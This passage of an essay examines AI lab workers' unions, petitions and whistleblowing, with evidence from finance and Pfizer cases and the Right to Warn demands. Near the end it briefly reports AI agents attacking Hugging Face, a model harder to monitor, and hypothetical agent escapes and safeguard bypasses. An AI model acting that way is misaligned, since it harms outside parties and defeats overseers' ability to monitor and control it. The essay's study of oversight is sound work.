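Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and that a simple majority of those voting would be enough. Google argues that the law would then let the union negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts staff work on. This is correct for compulsory recognition. The organisers' best hope is probably the right to refuse, because it is a term of employment that Google could agree to and it follows Lord Denning's advice on what makes a dispute lawful.

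Google may have other reasons to compromise. Steinhorn reports that Sofia Liguori, a researcher involved in the union drive, resigned and published her contract, which barred her from disparaging DeepMind for life. Google is now preparing to amend such contracts, according to Steinhorn, whose account comes mainly from union supporters.

### Letters about Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds of employees at its competitors Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*).

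The companies did not stand together. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards and said that it contained similar limits. Google's agreement, which the Pentagon confirmed in the spring, let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. A Google spokeswoman said in April that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to a report reproduced by traeai. The signatories wanted Google to hold a similar view, but they had asked it to refuse a contract rather than state a principle.

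The letter tried to address the fact that employees at a single lab have little influence over whether the work gets done, because the Pentagon can take a refused contract to another lab. To stop the work, they would need colleagues at every capable lab to make the same demand, and executives willing to lose the business.

### The petition to pace the frontier

The petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, took this reasoning further. It argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that each faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition did not ask any company to slow down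 yet.

The list had 1,134 signatories when the programmer akrolsmir saved a copy on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

Unusually for a workers' petition, many of the employers' leaders signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped to shape the wording.

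This makes the petition a weak example of contestation. It placed no immediate burden on the companies, and the staff who signed it were agreeing with their bosses. The list of names also hid disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google said that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Still, 267 people thought it safer not to give their names to a statement their own executives supported.

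### Does scarce talent give employees power?

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers had won concessions because they shared a culture and were hard to replace. He used a standard definition of bargaining power: the ability to impose losses on the other side if it does not agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made much the same point in 2019, saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

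Belfield cautioned that this might not last. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and universities were training more. Companies might also need fewer exceptional people once they moved from research to routine products, and a larger workforce might have less of a common culture.

The best-known researchers are still scarce. Curi (2026) reports in *AI's rebellion phase* that companies competing for them in 2025 offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people.

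OpenAI's staff had demonstrated this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. About 95% of employees signed a petition to bring him back, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, and Fortune (2023) reported that signatories threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him. Because Microsoft had offered them jobs, the employees would have lost little by leaving, while OpenAI would have lost nearly all its staff.

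OpenAI employees may have swayed their leadership again in 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. In September Brockman told staff that he no longer planned to give a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff. OpenAI also came to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees told Axios they had helped bring this about. But Curi adds that public anger and safety incidents were pushing executives the same way.

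The failures suggest that scarce skills give workers the most leverage when the company has little to lose by conceding. Project Maven was reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million to Google when it gave the contract up, whereas Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon. Brockman's donation was his own money, and OpenAI could do without it. No lab has publicly abandoned a major model because its staff asked it to. Some workers are also easier to replace than others. Google could replace most of those it dismissed over Nimbus, and in October 2026 even OpenAI's safety researchers, who have rare skills, proved dispensable.

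Belfield did not discuss the possibility that AI would do the researchers' own work. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In the short run, automation may make the remaining experts more valuable, since each directs more work and a mistake does more damage. It also makes a strike less effective, because software agents can keep working while their supervisors are away. Some DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

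They are probably right about the timing. Belfield's claim still holds for a few hundred elite researchers but seems much weaker for the thousands of other people at the same companies. If labs succeed in automating research, even the elite researchers will lose much of their leverage, but a written contract would last longer than that leverage.

### Nobody elected the employees

A common objection to collective action by lab employees is that they have no democratic mandate. They are rich by most people's standards and often own shares in the companies they criticise. This matters because powerful employees don't always push for more caution, as the OpenAI petition of November 2023 showed. OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests above those of its investors, and its board was supposed to enforce that. Employees, many of whom held valuable equity, used their power to overrule the board.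 The board never explained its decision properly, so staff could reasonably have thought it was wrecking the company. A commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on LessWrong, went too far in concluding that nearly all of them must oppose the charter.

One reply is that nobody elected the executives either. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, adds that governments often depend on powerful technology companies and so hesitate to restrain them, which leaves the people who build the systems as one of the few remaining checks. This is a good argument for listening to employees, though it gives less support to letting them decide.

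What workers ask for also matters. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act, which leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have since made a similar appeal, calling on the labs to coordinate in pacing development in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The objection is stronger against DeepMind's organisers when they demand that Google stop supplying the US military. American voters elected the government that runs the military, but nobody elected the few hundred researchers in London. The organisers could answer that the people the weapons might kill did not get to vote for that government either. A right to refuse avoids most of the difficulty, because each employee decides only what he or she will build, and Google can still give the work to someone else.

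## Whether speaking up changed what companies did

A whistleblower may get money back for the government or investors, get wrongdoers punished, or get a company to change its conduct. The first two outcomes are easier to count, but a company can pay and carry on as before. Workers who object to a dangerous drug or AI model mostly want the company to change its conduct, and there is less evidence that whistleblowing achieves this.

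### Penalties and prison sentences

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examined US enforcement actions over misleading company accounts since 2002. It identified whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints employees filed with the Labor Department. When an employee had blown the whistle, companies and executives paid higher penalties, prison sentences were longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

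Their working paper, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covers a longer period. Of the 1,133 enforcement actions it examines from 1978 to 2012, 145 involved a whistleblower. On average, companies in those cases paid about $77 million more than in otherwise similar cases, employees paid $39 million more, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. Call and his co-authors credited whistleblowers with $16.9 billion in extra penalties, or 21% of all penalties in the period.

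These comparisons don't prove that the whistleblowers caused the difference. An employee may be more willing to risk a career over a huge fraud than a small one, and a huge fraud brings a large penalty anyway. To account for this, the researchers adjusted for the length and seriousness of each violation. They also tried reweighting the cases to make the two groups more alike, which raised the whistleblowers' share to 27.5%. But they could not tell how strong the evidence would have been without the employee. They also left out every tip that led to no enforcement action, so the results show only what a whistleblower adds to a case that regulators pursue.

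### Whether misconduct fell

In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Jaron Wilde, one of the same researchers, followed 317 listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010. After the complaints, these companies misreported their finances less and became less aggressive about avoiding tax, compared with similar companies that had no known complaint. The effect lasted at least two years.

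Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may look at them more closely. This is consistent with how few employees won such complaints at the time, because companies may have been reacting to the prospect of an investigation, whether or not the employee received anything.

Misreporting at the companies in Wilde's study may have fallen for reasons other than the whistleblowing. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, these companies had been significantly more likely than others to misreport before the complaint. Companies with unusually bad accounts tend to move back towards the average anyway, for instance because an auditor objects or the finance chief leaves. A comparison group reduces this problem but may not remove it. Wilde's study also excludes whistleblowers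 who never complained of retaliation, including those whose managers listened to them.

Berger and Lee studied deterrence among companies in general, including those that nobody had accused. Dodd-Frank's reward programme began to cover all listed US companies at almost the same time in 2011, which left no obvious comparison group, so they used differences in state law to find one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts that could cover financial fraud against the state. If the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company, an employee who exposed fraud there might already qualify for a reward. Dodd-Frank therefore made less difference to those companies than to the rest.

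Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. After 2011 the risk fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Using an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, they calculated that the programme kept about 1.9% of large listed companies from committing it. The state laws had also reduced the risk, by 11.5%, and by more where whistleblowers stood to gain more money. An earlier dissertation by Lee had estimated the state laws' effect at 7%, so its size depends on the model.

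This is better evidence of cause than Wilde's, because it doesn't start from companies that were already in trouble. But few managers may have worried about a pension fund's rights under a state law, in which case something else, such as another part of Dodd-Frank, must explain the gap between the groups. Another weakness is that the F-score measures signs of manipulation rather than proven fraud, so managers who had become better at hiding manipulation would also score well.

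In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) used Medicare's payment records to study several successful whistleblower suits. He estimated that the suits, which settled for $1.9 billion, saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring overbilling. If that is right, the money recovered is only a small part of the benefit. But he chose successful suits, and the average suit probably saves much less.

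### Pfizer settles twice

The drug maker Pfizer is the main counterexample. Its case began with Warner-Lambert, which sold the epilepsy drug Neurontin. David Franklin, a former medical liaison there, filed a qui tam suit in late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing*. US companies may promote a drug only for FDA-approved uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others. Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for migraine, pain and bipolar disorder, even though a study had found that a placebo worked at least as well for bipolar disorder. It paid doctors to attend lavish weekends, and at one event it planted people in the audience to ask helpful questions.

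The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) says unapproved uses grew tremendously until at least 2001, more than four years after Franklin sued. As part of the May 2004 settlement, Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, signed a corporate integrity agreement, a contract with the government requiring it to train and supervise its sales staff.

In September 2009 Pfizer settled again. Its executives had told more than 100 salespeople to promote the painkiller Bextra for acute pain of all kinds, according to The Day's *Pfizer, other drug makers have history of breaking FDA rules*. Because of safety concerns, the FDA had refused to approve several of the uses and doses Pfizer promoted. The settlement also covered the drugs Geodon, Zyvox and Lyrica. JURIST's *Pfizer settles health care fraud suit for record $2.3 billion* (2009) reports that Pfizer denied the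 civil allegations except those about promoting Zyvox.

| Settlement | Total | Criminal part | Civil part | Paid to whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurontin, May 2004 | $430 million | $240 million | $190 million | $24.64 million to Franklin |
| Bextra and other drugs, September 2009 | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1 billion | Over $102 million to six people |

Mike Loucks, the acting US Attorney in Massachusetts, said that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws elsewhere while it negotiated with his office over Neurontin (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*).

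Critics concluded that fines had become a cost of doing business. The Neurontin settlement came to about two months' sales of the drug, which brought in $2.7 billion in 2003. Bass, in *Pfizer's $2.3 Billion Fine Is Only the Tip of the Iceberg*, writes that the 2009 settlement was Pfizer's fourth over illegal marketing since 2002 and cites a New York Times calculation that it equalled less than three weeks of the company's sales.

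Most of Pfizer's sales were legal, so that comparison makes the fine look smaller than it was. A better comparison is between the penalty and what the company gained by breaking the law. Warner-Lambert's plea agreement put the losses from its crimes at $150 million. If the company gained about the same amount, $430 million would deter a repeat only if the chance of having to pay was above roughly one in three. The gain may well have been larger, in which case the chance would have to be higher.

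If the government's allegations about Lyrica were correct, Pfizer promoted the drug illegally while the 2004 agreement was in force, because Lyrica did not go on sale in the United States until 2005. Pfizer's defenders can still argue that the 2009 case is a poor test of the agreement. Bextra left the market in 2005, so most of its illegal promotion must have happened before the agreement or soon after. POGO's *Big Penalties for Big Pharma* also acknowledges that Warner-Lambert's offences came before Pfizer bought it.

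The second agreement was stricter. It ran for five years with annual reviews, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer to Pay $2.3 Billion, Undergo Annual Reviews for Off-Label Promotion*, and senior executives and board members had to certify compliance every year. This gave them a personal reason to check what the sales staff were doing. It is hard to show that the agreement worked as officials expected. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that free speech protects some truthful promotion of unapproved uses, which made off-label promotion cases harder to bring against any company. In 2018 Pfizer paid nearly $24 million to settle allegations that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the price of its drugs, and it signed another five-year agreement. The second agreement may have changed how Pfizer promoted its drugs, but it did not end the company's legal trouble over its sales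 practices.

### The four Right to Warn demands

As far as is publicly known, no AI company has yet paid a penalty because of a whistleblower. The best available evidence on whether speaking up changed the companies' behavior is what they did about the four demands in the June 2024 Right to Warn letter.

The first demand, an end to gag clauses, has had the most success. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms in May. According to AIWI, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that his company had been removing similar terms since 1 June, three days before the letter. The letter therefore caused neither change, but one of its organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a large part in OpenAI's. The company had apparently used such terms since 2017 and gave them up only after his refusal to sign became public. Of all the changes at AI labs, this one is most clearly due to an employee,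 though it also required a journalist's reporting. Google is now preparing to amend its contracts too.

The second demand was for a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to a hotline it had opened about two months earlier, and it expanded its published whistleblowing policy in January 2026. AIWI, which campaigns for such policies, says it is unclear how separate the reporting process is from executives and the legal department, and that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. Governments have done more than the labs to open routes to regulators. The EU has its reporting tool, and in September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use an anonymous portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). No leading lab appears to have set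 up the independent body the signatories wanted.

OpenAI agreed with the third demand in principle, saying in 2024 that "rigorous debate is crucial". Forlini reports that in October 2026 the three safety researchers it had dismissed wrote that such terminations were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, but if they are right about that fear, the culture has suffered whatever the reason for the dismissals. Anthropic seems more tolerant in practice, since its head of alignment science publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning while still working there.

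The fourth demand was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No leading company is known to have accepted it.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gag clauses | Dropped from standard exit terms in 2024 | Dropped from standard severance terms in 2024 | Preparing changes | No disclosed protection as of January 2026 |
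| Anonymous reporting | Hotline and published policy | Internal channel | Google's general helpline | General helpline |
| Open criticism | Endorsed in 2024, in dispute since the 2026 dismissals | Tolerated in practice | Staff still asking for it | No known commitment |
| No punishment for publishing confidential warnings | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment |

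Signing the letter does not seem to have ended anyone's career. The only named signatory then working at Google DeepMind still leads a research team there, and two former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories may have had more to lose, and what happened to them isn't publicly known.

### What the labs build and release

All four demands concern how workers may speak. Cases in which an employee changed what a lab built or released are much harder to find. Google gave up Project Maven after staff protested, but later returned to military work. The US government caused the delays to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in 2026.

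Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board to broker a commitment among several companies to keep AI models' reasoning comprehensible, so that people can check it for signs of danger. That commitment would have affected the models themselves. But OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Koch and his co-authors, the company's own paper describes as harder to monitor. Balesni's efforts may have kept the model from being even harder to monitor, but there is no public evidence either way.

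Employees have had some influence through the law. The expert panel behind California's SB 53 cited the Right to Warn letter. The letter was only one influence, since an earlier California bill had also included whistleblower protections.

Journalists can also give a whistleblower too much credit. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says Coxon's resignation got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. But John Thune had already begun work on the bill, so Coxon probably only made the subject more urgent.

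### Why the effects are harder to measure at AI labs

Berger, Lee and Wilde could compare hundreds of companies that publish accounts in the same format every year. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and researchers have no equivalent of the F-score for safety and no similar group of companies without whistleblowers to compare them with. Call and his co-authors could start from a list of enforcement actions. But if an AI company creates a danger without breaking the law, there is no enforcement action, so researchers can't use penalties to identify the cases in which an employee was right.

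Success is also hard to see. Suppose a tester persuades a lab to postpone an experiment until it has fixed the test environment, and no agent escapes. Even the tester may not know whether the warning prevented an escape or the agent would never have tried. Researchers can compare patients who took a medicine already on sale with patients who didn't, as David Graham did with Vioxx, but they can't make that kind of comparison for a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

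Outsiders may not even learn about the failures. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and Koch and his co-authors say OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If an attack can stay hidden that long, outsiders are even less likely to learn of one that an employee prevented.

Labs could still record smaller things, such as how often an agent gets past a safeguard, how often a safety objection delays a test, and what happens after managers overrule an objection. Joe Benton has proposed that companies report near-misses, which would make some of this public. The counts could mislead, because a lab whose staff felt free to report would probably record more near-misses at first, even if its models were becoming safer.
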